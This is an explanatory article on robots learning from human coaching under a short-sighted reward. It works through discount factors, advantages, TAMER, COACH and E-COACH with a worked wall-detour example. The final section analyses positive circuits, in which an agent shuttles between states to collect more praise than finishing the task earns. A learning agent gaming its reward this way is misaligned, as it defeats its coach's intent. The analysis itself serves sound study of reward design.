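# Human coaching of robots that learn from a short-sighted reward

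## Short-sighted rewards and what a coach can add

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as the program that controls a robot, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually favours actions that earn more of it. Before training starts, an engineer usually writes the rule that computes this number, which is then called the built-in reward. In human coaching, a person also watches the robot while it learns, and praises, blames, advises or corrects it, or takes over the controls. Research papers call this person a trainer, a teacher or a coach. A coach can supply foresight. A robot may fail a long task because neither its reward nor the way it weighs that reward makes a temporary setback worth accepting, even though a person watching can see where the setback leads.

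### States, rewards and returns

The theory divides time into steps. At each step, the robot is in some state s (its position and sensor readings) and chooses an action a. Its policy π gives the probability π(a | s) that it chooses a in state s. The robot then receives a reward r = R(s, a) and enters a new state.

A single reward is a poor guide to a long task, so the agent's target is a sum over the future, the discounted return:

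G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. In an example from Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent 15 steps away and 0.84 to one 17 steps away. At γ = 0, the agent ignores all rewards after the present step, so it is completely short-sighted, or myopic.

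Chance plays a part in most tasks, so the useful quantity is the average return. The value function gives that average for a robot that starts in s and follows π:

V(s) = E[G | start in s, follow π]

If the robot first takes some particular action a and follows π only afterwards, the average is the action value Q(s, a). The difference between the two is the advantage, which measures how much better or worse that action is than the policy's usual conduct in s:

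A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Current robotics uses these old definitions unchanged, for example in *RLinf-VLA* (2025), a framework for training models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements.

An episodic task ends at a goal or a failure and then starts again, while a continuing task runs without such breaks. The distinction matters a good deal when a person gives the rewards.

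### A short-sighted reward and a short-sighted agent

"Short-sighted" can describe the reward or the agent, and people often confuse the two. A short-sighted reward encourages immediate progress even where the task requires a temporary loss. A short-sighted agent has a discount factor γ at or near 0, and so gives later rewards little or no weight, however well the engineer designed the reward.

Suppose a robot stands at a wall, in state S0, with its goal on the other side. To get there it must pass through S1, S2, S3 and S4, and the first part of the way leads away from the goal. The built-in reward penalises moving away and pays for moving closer:

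| Robot is at | Reward for going on | Reward for the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| S0 (the wall) | −1 | 0 for staying |
| S1 | −1 | +1 for turning back |
| S2 | +1 | +1 for turning back |
| S3 | +1 | |
| S4 | +10 (reaches the goal) | |

Seen from the wall, the whole detour is worth

−1 − γ + γ² + γ³ + 10γ⁴

and staying put is worth 0. At γ = 0 the detour comes to −1, at γ = 0.5 to −0.5, and at γ = 0.9 to 6.2. The sum crosses zero at a γ of about 0.57. Below that figure a robot that has learned everything there is to learn about this little world will still, quite correctly by its own lights, stay at the wall.

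A robot needs a higher γ to start the detour than to finish it. At S1, the rest of the detour is worth −1 + γ + γ² + 10γ³. When γ is 0.5, this equals the +1 for turning back. A robot with a γ of 0.55 would therefore complete the detour if placed at S1, but would never set out from S0. The advantage function expresses the same facts for individual actions. For a robot with γ = 0 that stays at the wall, leaving has an advantage of −1. For a robot with γ = 0.9 that takes the detour, waiting one step first has an advantage of −0.62, because the delay reduces the detour's value from 6.2 to 5.58.

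Raising γ makes the agent more far-sighted but may still leave it with a bad reward. If the +10 is removed and only the payments for progress remain, the detour is worth −(1 + γ)²(1 − γ), which is negative for every γ below 1 and zero at γ = 1. No value of γ makes this detour worth taking, because there is no large reward at the end. If instead the +10 is kept and every other reward is set to zero, the detour is worth 10γ⁴. The reward no longer punishes the first steps, but an agent with γ = 0 still has no reason to move. With γ = 0.1, the detour is worth 0.001, which any noise in the agent's estimates would hide.

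How large γ must be to count as far-sighted depends on the task. Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, defines myopic discount factors by reference to Blackwell optimal policies, which remain best for every γ close enough to 1. By that definition, a γ of 0.5 is myopic at this wall but might be adequate for another task.

How far ahead an agent looks also depends on the length of its time steps. By the rule of thumb in *Reinforcement Learning*, its horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) steps, so at γ = 0.95 and ten steps a second it looks two seconds ahead. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, point to a project that used a γ of 0.99 with steps of only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second ahead kept only about 13% of its value. The robot at the wall has the same problem if each leg of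 the detour takes ten seconds of driving and the controller acts every tenth of a second. Each leg is then 100 steps. With γ at 0.99, a reward that far ahead keeps about 37% of its value, and the robot stays where it is. It would need a γ of about 0.994 to take the detour.

### Why designers do not simply raise γ

In a world of six places, setting γ to 0.9 solves the problem. Knox and Stone observe that designers who program a reward function in advance rarely set γ below 0.9. But real detours are longer than five moves, and at γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 that is 22 steps away no longer outweighs an immediate reward of −1. Long tasks need values of γ much closer to 1, which require more computation.

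First, looking far ahead takes more data, because a return that adds up many uncertain rewards is noisy to estimate. In *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) generated 1,000 random problems on a four-by-four grid and had a learning algorithm estimate values from small samples. They compared the estimates with the true values at γ = 0.99. When data were scarce, an algorithm that ran with a lower γ came closer to those far-sighted values than one that ran with 0.99. They also proved that, for a standard method, lowering γ produces exactly the same updates as keeping it high and adding a penalty on large value estimates, apart from a rescaling of rewards and step size. The lower γ helps because this penalty damps spurious errors.

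The benefit was weaker where the data covered the states unevenly. A robot that stays close to its wall collects such uneven data, so this argument for a low γ is probably less persuasive for the robot than for the grid.

A theoretical bound gives some idea of how much more data a longer planning horizon requires. Jiang and colleagues proved it in 2015 for agents that plan with a model learned from samples, and *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) restates it. The possible loss has two parts. One comes from short-sightedness and vanishes as the planning γ approaches the true one. The other is estimation error, which grows with 1/(1 − γ)² and falls only with the square root of the number of samples. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies 1/(1 − γ)² by 100, and cancelling that takes 10,000 times as many samples. This is a worst-case guarantee and actual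 robots may lose less, but it agrees with the experiments that a middling γ does best and that the best γ rises as data accumulate. Some designers therefore raise γ gradually during training. *POMRL* (2022) cites such agents and describes a long planning horizon from the start as potentially both resource-intensive and sub-optimal.

More data may not be enough, either. Most value-learning methods update the estimate for one state from the estimate for the next, so an error at S4 spreads to S3, then to S2, and so on back to the wall. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) compared a standard algorithm that works link by link with a variant that skips several links at a time. The standard algorithm built up large errors over long horizons, and tuning its settings did not fix this. The paper offers this accumulation of errors as a hypothesis about why such methods scale poorly, and the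 tuning result supports it but does not prove it.

All this matters more for a physical robot, which can only gather experience in real time. Each failed attempt wears the hardware, and someone has to spend time resetting the robot. Training in simulation helps with walls and floors, but much less when the robot has to work among people, whose behaviour simulators reproduce badly.

A coach looks ahead for the robot, so the robot has to learn only which action is right at the moment. Knox and Stone call that kind of objective "profoundly easier" to maximise, but they also point out that a coach who can convey only the merits of the present action has to micromanage.

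### Where the word "coaching" comes from

Roboticists borrowed the word "coaching" from sport and dance. *Coaching* (Riley, Ude and colleagues, 2006) examines how human coaches pass on motor skills and describes an interface, modeled on that process, for a humanoid robot with 30 joints. The coach gave commands such as "higher", "faster", "smoother" and "bend", each of which called a function that altered the robot's trajectory. To teach a throw, the coach first demonstrated it in front of cameras. The recorded motion was too jerky for the robot to execute, so the coaches asked for "smoother" several times, then "faster", then "higher" to lengthen the throw, watching the result of each change before choosing the next command. When they moved the basket, they coached the robot again until the ball went in. The robot had no reward function, and only the coaches evaluated its throws. The approach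 was meant to open such work to non-specialists, but the coaches in the throwing experiment were the researchers themselves. The paper is an influential early use of coaching in robotics but not the first, as it cites 2003 projects on a walking biped and a mobile robot.

The term "coaching" reached reinforcement learning soon afterwards. Hirokawa and Suzuki (2010), in *Coaching to Enhance the Online Behavior Learning of a Robotic Agent*, cite both Riley's system and the biped project, and replace the movement vocabulary with judgements of good and bad, which the agent uses to revise its reward function as it goes. According to *Coaching Robots with Subjective Feedbacks*, the project page of their Tsukuba laboratory, UTAIL, teaching needs an adequate evaluation function in advance, while a coached agent learns that function from the person along with the behaviour. Grüneberg and Suzuki, in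 *A lesson from subjective computing*, add that the coach need not be omniscient. They report that a robotic arm learned with such hints to swing up a pendulum and balance it, a task at which ordinary reinforcement learning with the same reward function failed completely. One coach in the simulated version also failed, because she gave too much negative feedback.

### The channels a coach can use

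A robot stuck at S0 is in a local optimum, a position from which every small change makes matters worse. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, list this among the situations in which human experts can help, along with exploration of large state spaces. This help takes many forms. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, sort the human's signals partly by timing, with guidance concerning future actions and feedback concerning past ones.

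Evaluative feedback is the simplest form of coaching. The coach judges what the robot has just done by pressing a button, saying "Bravo!" or giving a number between −1 and 1. This judgement already takes the future into account, because a coach who presses "good" as the robot leaves the wall does so with the goal four moves ahead in mind. Whether the robot benefits depends on how its program treats the feedback. The program may treat it as a judgement of that one action, or add it to a running total like any other reward. If it keeps a total, the robot may earn more praise by going round in circles than by reaching the goal.

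A coach gives advice before the robot acts. Najar and Chetouani use the word more broadly, for anything a teacher can communicate without performing the task. The coach can give general advice before training begins. For example, the rule "if a wall blocks the way, follow it to the end" applies even to walls the robot has never encountered. Other advice is specific to the current situation. The coach may narrow the choice to a few actions, name a single one, or name a destination and leave the steps to the robot. "Go left" specifies one move without explaining it. "Get to the far side" gives more information about the future than any judgment of a single step, because it specifies where the sequence of actions should end, but it is useful only if the robot can work out the steps or already has a suitable skill.

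With a correction, the coach tells the robot after a mistake what it should have done instead. This gives the robot more information than blame does. If it can move in four directions, "bad" still leaves three candidates, while a correction leaves one. The robot also has to use its records to apply the correction to the state it was in before the mistake, not its current state. Like "go left", a correction contains no information about later reward, so the robot learns which action was better but not why.

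In a takeover, the coach steers the robot directly for a while. Najar and Chetouani would class this as demonstration rather than advice, because the person performs part of the task. At the wall, the coach steers the robot through three moves to S3. Every remaining move from there earns an immediate reward, so even a robot with γ = 0 will finish the trip.

The robot will not necessarily have learned to make the trip alone. If it learns only from the built-in reward, it has learned from the coached trip that leaving the wall gives −1, which it would have found out by itself, and next time it stays. The same trip could help a robot with γ = 0.9 that had never gone past S1, because the +10 is now in its records and its learning algorithm can carry that value back to S0. The short-sighted robot has to learn from the coach's steering in some other way, for instance by treating it as behaviour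 to copy.

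## Learning from a coach's verdict on each action

A coach's praise and blame can teach a short-sighted robot to make the detour by itself, as long as the coach judges each action by where it leads. The robot then only has to compare the coach's verdicts on the actions currently available, so its discount factor can stay at 0.

### The wall as a far-sighted coach sees it

Take a coach who weighs the future with γ = 0.9. At S4 the robot can collect the 10, so S4 is worth 10. Every earlier place is worth its own reward plus 0.9 times the value of the next place:

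V(S3) = 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10

V(S2) = 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10

V(S1) = −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8

V(S0) = −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2

Leaving the wall has an advantage of 0, and staying there for a step has the −0.62 found earlier, which is 0.9 × 6.2 − 6.2. The same subtraction works for the other places, if turning back takes the robot one place back:

| Robot is at | Best value | Advantage of going on | Advantage of the alternative |
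|---|---|---|---|
| S0 (the wall) | 6.2 | 0 | −0.62 for staying |
| S1 | 8 | 0 | −1.42 for turning back |
| S2 | 10 | 0 | −1.8 for turning back |
| S3 | 10 | 0 | |
| S4 | 10 | 0 | |

Suppose a robot with γ = 0 ignores the built-in reward and keeps one number for each action in each place. All the numbers start at 0. The robot takes the action with the higher number and picks at random when they tie. After each action, the coach reports the advantage from the table, and the robot moves the number for that action a fifth of the way towards the report. In the unluckiest case, the robot first stays at the wall, which lowers the number for staying to −0.124. The number for leaving is still 0, so the robot leaves next. At S1 it turns back once, which lowers the number for turning back to −0.284, and at S2 it also turns back once. After these three negative reports, it completes the detour on every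 trip.

The coach still has to look further ahead than the robot does. A coach who discounted at 0.5 would value the detour at −0.5, as the robot did, and would teach it to stay. A coach who read out the built-in reward, −1 for leaving and 0 for staying, would also teach it to stay. The exact size of the verdicts matters much less, because this robot uses only their order. A coach who says "bad" for staying and "good" for leaving puts the two actions in the right order without using any numbers.

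### TAMER

Knox and Stone (2008) turned this principle into a working method called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). A TAMER agent has no built-in reward. It learns to predict the coach's verdict on each action and then takes the action with the best predicted verdict.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent that receives a reward at the end of a long task has to work out which of its earlier actions deserve the credit. Knox and Stone argue in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009) that an attentive coach removes this problem, because the coach considers an action's long-term effects and delivers a verdict shortly after the action. A companion paper, *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009), gives the example of a checkers move that loses no pieces now but will lose the game later. A program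 that scores only the finished game gives that move 0, but a human trainer who sees the danger can mark it as bad immediately. The agent then only has to do supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples, with the coach's verdicts as the labels.

It still has to decide which action a verdict belongs to. In Tetris, where an agent places one piece every couple of seconds, this is easy. A robot may act many times a second, and by the time the coach has pressed the button it has moved on. Knox and colleagues therefore share out each verdict over the recent past, according to how likely the coach was to be reacting to each moment. They took the shape of the curve from a psychologist's measurements of how long people need to search a display and press a button. Nothing within the last 0.3 seconds receives any credit. Further back the curve rises quickly and then tails off,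 following what statisticians call a gamma distribution (no relation to the discount factor). If f(x) is the height of the curve x seconds before the verdict, a step that lasted from t to t′ seconds ago receives the share

credit = ∫ f(x) dx, taken from t to t′.

With their parameters and a curve that starts 0.3 seconds before the verdict, a robot that acts five times a second would assign about 16% of the verdict to the step 0.3 to 0.5 seconds earlier. The four steps before that would get 26%, 21%, 15% and 9%, and earlier steps would share the rest.

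Next, the agent fits its model of the coach. Write H(s, a) for the human reward that the coach tends to give for action a in state s, and Ĥ(s, a) for the agent's prediction of it. When a verdict h arrives, the agent computes the error, which *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), a survey of such methods, writes as

δ = h − Ĥ(s, a)

and adjusts the model a little in the direction that shrinks it. In the simplest version the model is a weighted sum of features, such as the distance to the wall and the direction of travel. If several steps share a verdict, the agent adds up their features in proportion to their credit and corrects the prediction for the blend. Because the model works on features and not on a list of places, a verdict at one wall also changes the prediction at similar walls.

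If the coach gives no feedback, the agent changes nothing. Knox and Stone chose this rule because a silent coach may have stopped paying attention or may have left because they were satisfied with the result.

Finally, the agent takes the action with the highest Ĥ(s, a). It adds up no future verdicts, which amounts to setting γ to 0. The model may get the size of every verdict wrong and still produce the right behaviour, as long as

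Ĥ(s, a₁) > Ĥ(s, a₂) exactly when H(s, a₁) > H(s, a₂).

Knox and Stone found that such an agent explores enough for many tasks, even though it never experiments on its own. A good coach keeps criticizing an unwanted action until the agent's prediction for it drops below its prediction for another action, which the agent then tries. The robot at the wall did the same after its three reprimands. The method fails if the coach does not know about the right action.

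The verdict also has to apply to an action. When Knox and colleagues had the model predict human reward from the state alone, the agent did not learn appreciably. To convey a policy through such a model, a coach has to rank all the states correctly, and the agent has to know where each action will take it. Judging actions is much easier, because the coach only has to rate the best action above the others in the same state.

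TAMER was first tested on Tetris, where its coached agents learned quickly but peaked far below the best methods without a coach. By the third game, the coached agents cleared about 66 lines per game on average. Of the four methods without a coach in Knox and colleagues' comparison, one cleared 5 lines by then and the other three cleared none. But TAMER never improved on 66 lines, while a genetic algorithm went on to clear 586,103 after 3,000 games and another method reached 348,895 after 5,000. The comparison draws on published results from separate projects, so small differences mean little, but these gaps are large. For a robot that can't be allowed to fail 3,000 times, learning within three games may matter more than the eventual score.

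Researchers still use TAMER in much its original form. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024), which studies the teacher's voice as a source of feedback, uses a completely myopic TAMER agent that spreads each verdict over its latest actions. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes TAMER as reward replacement because human reward replaces the task's own. Knox and Stone later built a far-sighted version, VI-TAMER, which *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes as adding up predicted human reward with γ close to 1.

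### What people mean by praise and blame

TAMER works best if each verdict judges something the robot has just done, and if the same action keeps getting the same verdict. Neither condition was certain to hold. Knox and colleagues conjectured that a coach's standards rise as the robot improves. In their example, a dog owner who wants her dog to jump and touch a circle on the wall first rewards it for approaching the wall, and later only for touching the circle. They recommended learning methods that give more weight to recent verdicts.

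An earlier experiment had shown that people put more information into their feedback than the learning program is designed to use. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, had 18 people teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs into a bowl, stir them with a spoon, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen had about 10,000 possible states. Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the action values Q(s, a) from experience. The program treated people's feedback as ordinary reward, with γ set to 0.75. Participants could use the mouse to send any number from −1 to 1 at any time. They could also attach feedback to an object by clicking on it, but the program treated this like any other feedback. The researchers told participants that they could give feedback but not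 instructions, and paid them $5 to $10 depending on how well Sophie baked alone afterwards.

Many participants gave instructions anyway. If object messages were feedback, they should have concerned the object that Sophie had last used, but for eight people, fewer than half did. The clearest sign was that 15 of the 18 participants praised an empty bowl or tray on the shelf while Sophie was facing it. Such praise makes sense as a hint to pick up the object, but not as a comment on progress. In interviews, many confirmed that they had used object messages to point to what Sophie should use next.

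People also praised more than they blamed, with 69.8% of rewards positive on average. Sophie's progress does not explain this, because most participants already leaned towards praise in the first quarter of training, when she was still doing badly. Thomaz and colleagues offer two explanations. People may have treated Sophie as a pupil who needed encouragement, and several said they thought she would learn better from praise. Or they may have given up on blame because she did not visibly react to it. The experiment cannot separate the two. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) examines the same bias in connection with TAMER and how a robot's appearance affects it.

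People gave more feedback over the first three quarters of a session, although the researchers had expected them to tire and give less. By the third quarter, many were giving about one reward per action or more. Participants said they had come to see that their feedback worked even when Sophie did not respond at once. Meanwhile, many stopped using the object messages because they had correctly noticed that these made no special difference.

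The study was small and used a simulated robot, a software error cut four sessions short, and participants had rather more experience with machine learning than most people. The object messages may also have encouraged the pointing that the study found. Still, 17 of the 18 participants taught the robot to bake the cake, despite the mismatch between what they meant and how the program interpreted their feedback.

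Praise for an action the robot has not yet taken could do more damage at the wall. A coach might see the robot turn towards the open end and call "good!" to urge it on before it sets off. TAMER credits the praise to the last second or so, which the robot spent at S0, and raises the reward it predicts for staying. Encouragement given while the robot stands still does the same harm. TAMER's exploration also depends on blame, which people seem reluctant to give. Knox and colleagues accepted the finding about future actions and proposed that agents should use it, but saw no obvious rule for dividing a reward between what a robot has done and what it is about to do.

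In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether a coach's verdict on the same action depends on how the learner usually behaves. Other researchers had seen coaches give less praise as an agent improved, but fatigue could also explain this, and the experiment was meant to rule it out. Participants, recruited online, trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. A bad dog walked straight through the green, an alright dog avoided it by a needlessly long route, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. After each step, the participant moved a slider that ran from −50 (scolding and a mild electric shock) through "do nothing" to 50 (praise and treats).

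Each dog made three trips, and the researchers had fixed its behaviour in advance, whatever feedback it received. On the third trip every dog behaved in the alright way. What varied was the behaviour on the first two trips. The crucial figure is the verdict on the first step of the third trip, which was the same step for everyone:

| First two trips | Mean verdict | Median verdict |
|---|---|---|
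| Bad (the dog has improved) | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright (no change) | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good (the dog has got worse) | −10.8 | −18 |

People praised the step when it was an improvement and criticized it otherwise. Feedback for the improving dog differed significantly from feedback for each of the other two dogs, but feedback for those two did not differ significantly. A model that assigns one fixed human reward to each state and action, as TAMER's does, cannot represent feedback that depends on whether the step is an improvement.

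MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that people's feedback resembles the advantage under the learner's current policy. The experiment partly supports this, since it shows that the sign of a verdict can depend on past behaviour. But an action that a dog always takes has an advantage of 0 under its own policy. The unchanged dog should therefore have received a neutral verdict and the worsening dog the harshest one, yet the unchanged dog got the lowest average. Perhaps its trainers were still comparing it with the ideal route, or were losing patience with a dog that had already ignored two rounds of scolding.

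Later designs assume that a person's standards change over time. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) turns a person's scores into comparisons between pieces of behaviour within a short time window, because scores given at about the same time are more likely to reflect the same criteria.

### COACH

The advantage may be only a rough model of people's feedback, but it has properties that a teacher would want. Suppose the robot leaves the wall with some probability and reliably completes the detour once it has left. With γ = 0.9, the advantages under its current policy are:

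| Chance that the robot leaves | Advantage of leaving | Advantage of staying |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.2 | 0 |
| 10% | 2.94 | −0.33 |
| 50% | 0.56 | −0.56 |
| 90% | 0.07 | −0.61 |
| 100% | 0 | −0.62 |

Praise for leaving starts high and fades as the robot gets used to leaving, so the coach can gradually stop. Animal trainers call this diminishing returns. They also vary the strength of praise with the size of the improvement, and they reward a half-right action until the animal can do better. MacGlashan and colleagues use an example with three actions to show that the advantage reproduces this last practice. The second-best action has a positive advantage if the agent always takes the worst one, but a negative advantage once the agent has learned the best one.

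Fading praise is a problem for TAMER. If strong early praise has raised its prediction for leaving to 5 and the coach, still satisfied, now gives only 1, the error is −4 and the prediction falls. The robot then becomes less likely to repeat the action, even though it was rewarded. MacGlashan and colleagues deliberately caused this unlearning in a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot.

Their own algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the verdict to change the policy directly. The policy has adjustable parameters θ, and after each action the robot changes them by

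Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

where f is the feedback, α sets the size of the step, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which the parameters have to move to make action a more likely in state s. Positive feedback moves them in that direction and negative feedback in the opposite one. Dividing by π(s, a) makes up for the fact that the robot takes its favourite actions more often and would otherwise adjust them more often as well.

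This is the standard policy-gradient update, except that a human provides the feedback f. The theory requires f to equal, on average, the action value Q(s, a) minus some amount that depends only on the state. The advantage qualifies, since it subtracts V(s). Ordinary actor-critic methods train a second component, the critic, to estimate how much better or worse things went than expected. In COACH, the human coach provides this estimate instead. The update contains no γ and no sum over future steps, so the robot again relies on the coach to consider an action's later consequences. If the feedback is the advantage, the method converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) introduced Deep COACH, which extends the algorithm. It assumes that feedback is an unbiased estimate of the advantage, which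 is more than the dog experiment established.

COACH and TAMER respond very differently to the same coach. Suppose a COACH robot leaves the wall 10% of the time, with α at 0.05 and a standard rule for turning preferences into probabilities. One verdict of +2.94 on leaving raises the chance of leaving to 12.6%, while one verdict of −0.33 on staying raises it only to 10.03%. So this robot learns mostly from praise for a rare right move, whereas a single reprimand made the greedy robot leave the wall. That suits coaches who prefer to praise, but they can't praise leaving if the robot never does it.

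The table also assumes that the robot finishes the detour once it starts. A short-sighted robot that has learned from the built-in reward turns back at S1 for an immediate +1. If it does so every time, leaving the wall is worth −1 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.1, which is less than staying. A coach who reported the exact advantage under this robot's current policy would therefore give it negative feedback for leaving. The coach can avoid this by training the robot at S1 first. Once the robot goes on from S1 more than about 1.6% of the time, and continues to the goal, leaving the wall has a positive advantage. A real coach would probably praise the robot for leaving anyway, and rightly, because they would have the finished route in mind.

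In real time, COACH needs two further settings. People's verdicts arrive roughly 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late, so the robot applies each one to what it did d steps earlier. On the TurtleBot, which chose an action every 33 milliseconds, d was 6, or about 0.2 seconds. The robot also keeps an eligibility trace, a fading memory of recent actions, which it updates at every step:

e ← λe + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

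θ ← θ + α · f · e

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the memory fades. At λ = 0, a verdict affects only one action. With steps of 33 milliseconds, an action's share of the verdict halves in a little under half a second at λ = 0.95, and in nearly four minutes at λ = 0.9999. The TurtleBot kept one trace with λ = 0.95 for ordinary praise and blame, and another with λ = 0.9999 for a special +4 button that let the coach reward a whole sequence of actions. When the coach is silent, f is 0 and nothing changes.

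To compare the algorithms without the vagaries of human coaches, MacGlashan and colleagues let a program give the feedback on a grid of 8 by 5 squares. The agent had to get from one corner to the next, a goal worth +5, and the direct way led over squares that cost 1 each. The program gave either the bare task reward, or a reward that included +1 for every action that matched the best policy, or the exact advantage under the learner's current policy. The researchers ran each combination 99 times:

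| Simulated feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | learns well | can fail | poor at λ = 0, reasonable at λ = 0.9 |
| +1 for matching the best policy | performs poorly, because it avoids ending the trial | best | nearly as good |
| Advantage | flounders for most of the time; 14% of runs still do badly after 100 trials | very poor at first; 29% of runs never improve | best |

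Each method did best with the feedback that its designers had in mind. The TAMER in this test was a simplified one. As printed, its rule adds a fifth of each verdict to the stored number, whereas the original corrects a prediction by its error, so the 29% may say little about the published method. COACH came closest to coping with everything, but only with a longer trace for the task reward. The wall shows why the trace matters there. If the feedback is the built-in reward and the robot completes the detour, the verdicts that reach the decision to leave add up to

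−1 − λ + λ² + λ³ + 10λ⁴

which is the value of the detour with λ in the place of γ. A COACH robot fed on such rewards learns to leave only if λ is above 0.57. The trace then supplies foresight that the feedback lacks.

### When the feedback is something else

A robot cannot predict which kind of feedback its coach will choose. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) therefore examines what COACH learns from each of three kinds: one-step reward, policy agreement (1 if the action is what the coach would have done, 0 if not) and the advantage.

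They argue that with one-step reward, COACH converges but may settle on the wrong policy, because it ignores the task's discount factor, γ. It behaves as if γ were 1, so it can give later rewards too much weight. In their example, going left brings 4 and then 10 a step later, while going right brings 10 at once. Left is better only if γ is above 0.6, but COACH prefers it whatever γ is. They expect a poor policy under agreement feedback for the same reason. The paper is inconsistent about advantage feedback. Its abstract includes the advantage among the cases in which COACH can behave sub-optimally, but in the analysis they accept MacGlashan and colleagues' argument that COACH should converge.

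Their variant, episodic COACH or E-COACH, counts the steps t since the start of the trial, multiplies the feedback by γᵗ, and lets the trace keep every action of the trial at full strength:

e ← e + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

θ ← θ + α · γᵗ · f · e

An action taken at step t stays in the trace for the rest of the trial, so its total weight in the update is γᵗ times the discounted sum of all the feedback that follows it. If the feedback is the one-step reward, that sum is the return, and the expected update equals that of REINFORCE, a textbook policy-gradient method. Shah and colleagues conclude from this that E-COACH converges to a local optimum or to a saddle point, a policy where the gradient is zero but some changes would still bring improvement. The result requires the coach to give consistent rewards. The calculation also treats the policy as fixed during a trial, although the algorithm changes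 it at every step, which is harmless only if α is small.

If the coach reports the exact advantage of each action under the robot's current policy, the expected update is again the policy gradient. An action's advantage is how much better or worse it is than the policy's average, so the advantages of future actions average out to 0 while the robot follows that policy. Later verdicts therefore add noise to the update for an earlier action but do not change its expected value.

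Policy agreement needs stronger assumptions. The coach must have one fixed target policy in mind, with a single right action in each state, and γ must be below 1 if the task never ends. The proof treats agreement with this policy as the reward of a second task. It assumes that E-COACH finds a policy that differs from an optimal policy for the second task by at most δ on average over the states the optimal policy visits. If every optimal policy for the second task is also optimal for the real one, the loss on the real task is at most Wδ, where W is the larger of the magnitudes of the best and worst achievable values. The earlier result guarantees only a local optimum or a saddle point, so it does not guarantee that E-COACH finds such a near-optimal policy.

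In a simulation on a 10 by 10 grid, with ten runs of each method, E-COACH and Q-learning did well under all three kinds of feedback. TAMER did badly with one-step reward, as any method must if it relies on the coach to look ahead, and it had difficulty with the advantage. Shah and colleagues suggest that TAMER should succeed if it can track the advantage as it changes, because the action with the highest advantage is always optimal. This is false at the wall if the robot always turns back at S1, because staying then has the higher advantage.

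Their good result for Q-learning under policy agreement is also hard to reconcile with the earlier comparison, in which a similar signal led Q-learning to avoid the goal. The proof for policy agreement gives the target policy a value of 1 + γ + γ² + ..., which assumes that the coach's approval continues forever. If the trial stops at the goal, so does the approval. With γ = 0.9, a robot at S2 that finishes the detour collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. If it instead shuttles between S2 and S1 indefinitely, getting 0 for each step back and 1 for each step forward, it collects 4.74.

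## What happens when the robot adds up a coach's rewards over time

A coach has to teach a robot with γ = 0 every move. This is no longer necessary if the robot adds up human reward over time, as it would a built-in reward, because praise for reaching the goal then also counts in favour of the steps that lead there. But the robot can then end up in a positive circuit, a loop of actions that collects more praise than finishing the task does. The robot that shuttled between S1 and S2 for 4.74 was in such a loop.

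### Praise at the wall

Suppose the robot at the wall has no built-in reward, and the coach gives +1 for each of the five steps towards the goal and 0 for anything else. With γ = 0.9, finishing is worth

1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ = 4.10

Going back and forth between S0 and S1 earns 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on forever, which is worth

1 / (1 − γ²) = 5.26

The robot therefore never finishes, even though the coach has not praised any wrong move. This loop earns more than finishing once the discount factor γ exceeds about 0.86. If the robot can also turn back at S4, it earns even more by walking to S4 and then moving back and forth between S4 and S3, one step from the goal. Starting from the wall, this is worth 6.55, and a robot that maximises its human reward will not finish once γ exceeds about 0.62.

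The coach could try to make the last step worth more than the loop by giving it a large reward. At γ = 0.9 that reward has to exceed 4.7, and at γ = 0.99 it has to be about 50. At γ = 1 no reward is large enough, because the loop's total reward grows without limit.

Blame works better. If the coach gives −1 for turning back, the value of the loop between S0 and S1 falls to 0.53, well below the value of finishing. But the coach has to be fairly consistent. At γ = 0.9, if the coach overlooks a third of the robot's turns at S4, the robot still has a reason to stay in the loop there.

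Another solution is to let the task continue after the robot reaches the goal. The robot starts again at the wall and keeps adding to the same sum of rewards. Reaching the goal repeatedly then earns 1 on every step, which is worth 10 at γ = 0.9. No loop can match that, because every loop contains a step that earns nothing.

The ending matters because of where the coach sets the zero point. If a generous coach adds a constant c to every verdict, every policy in a continuing task gains c/(1 − γ), so their order stays the same. In an episodic task, a trip of n steps gains

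c(1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ)

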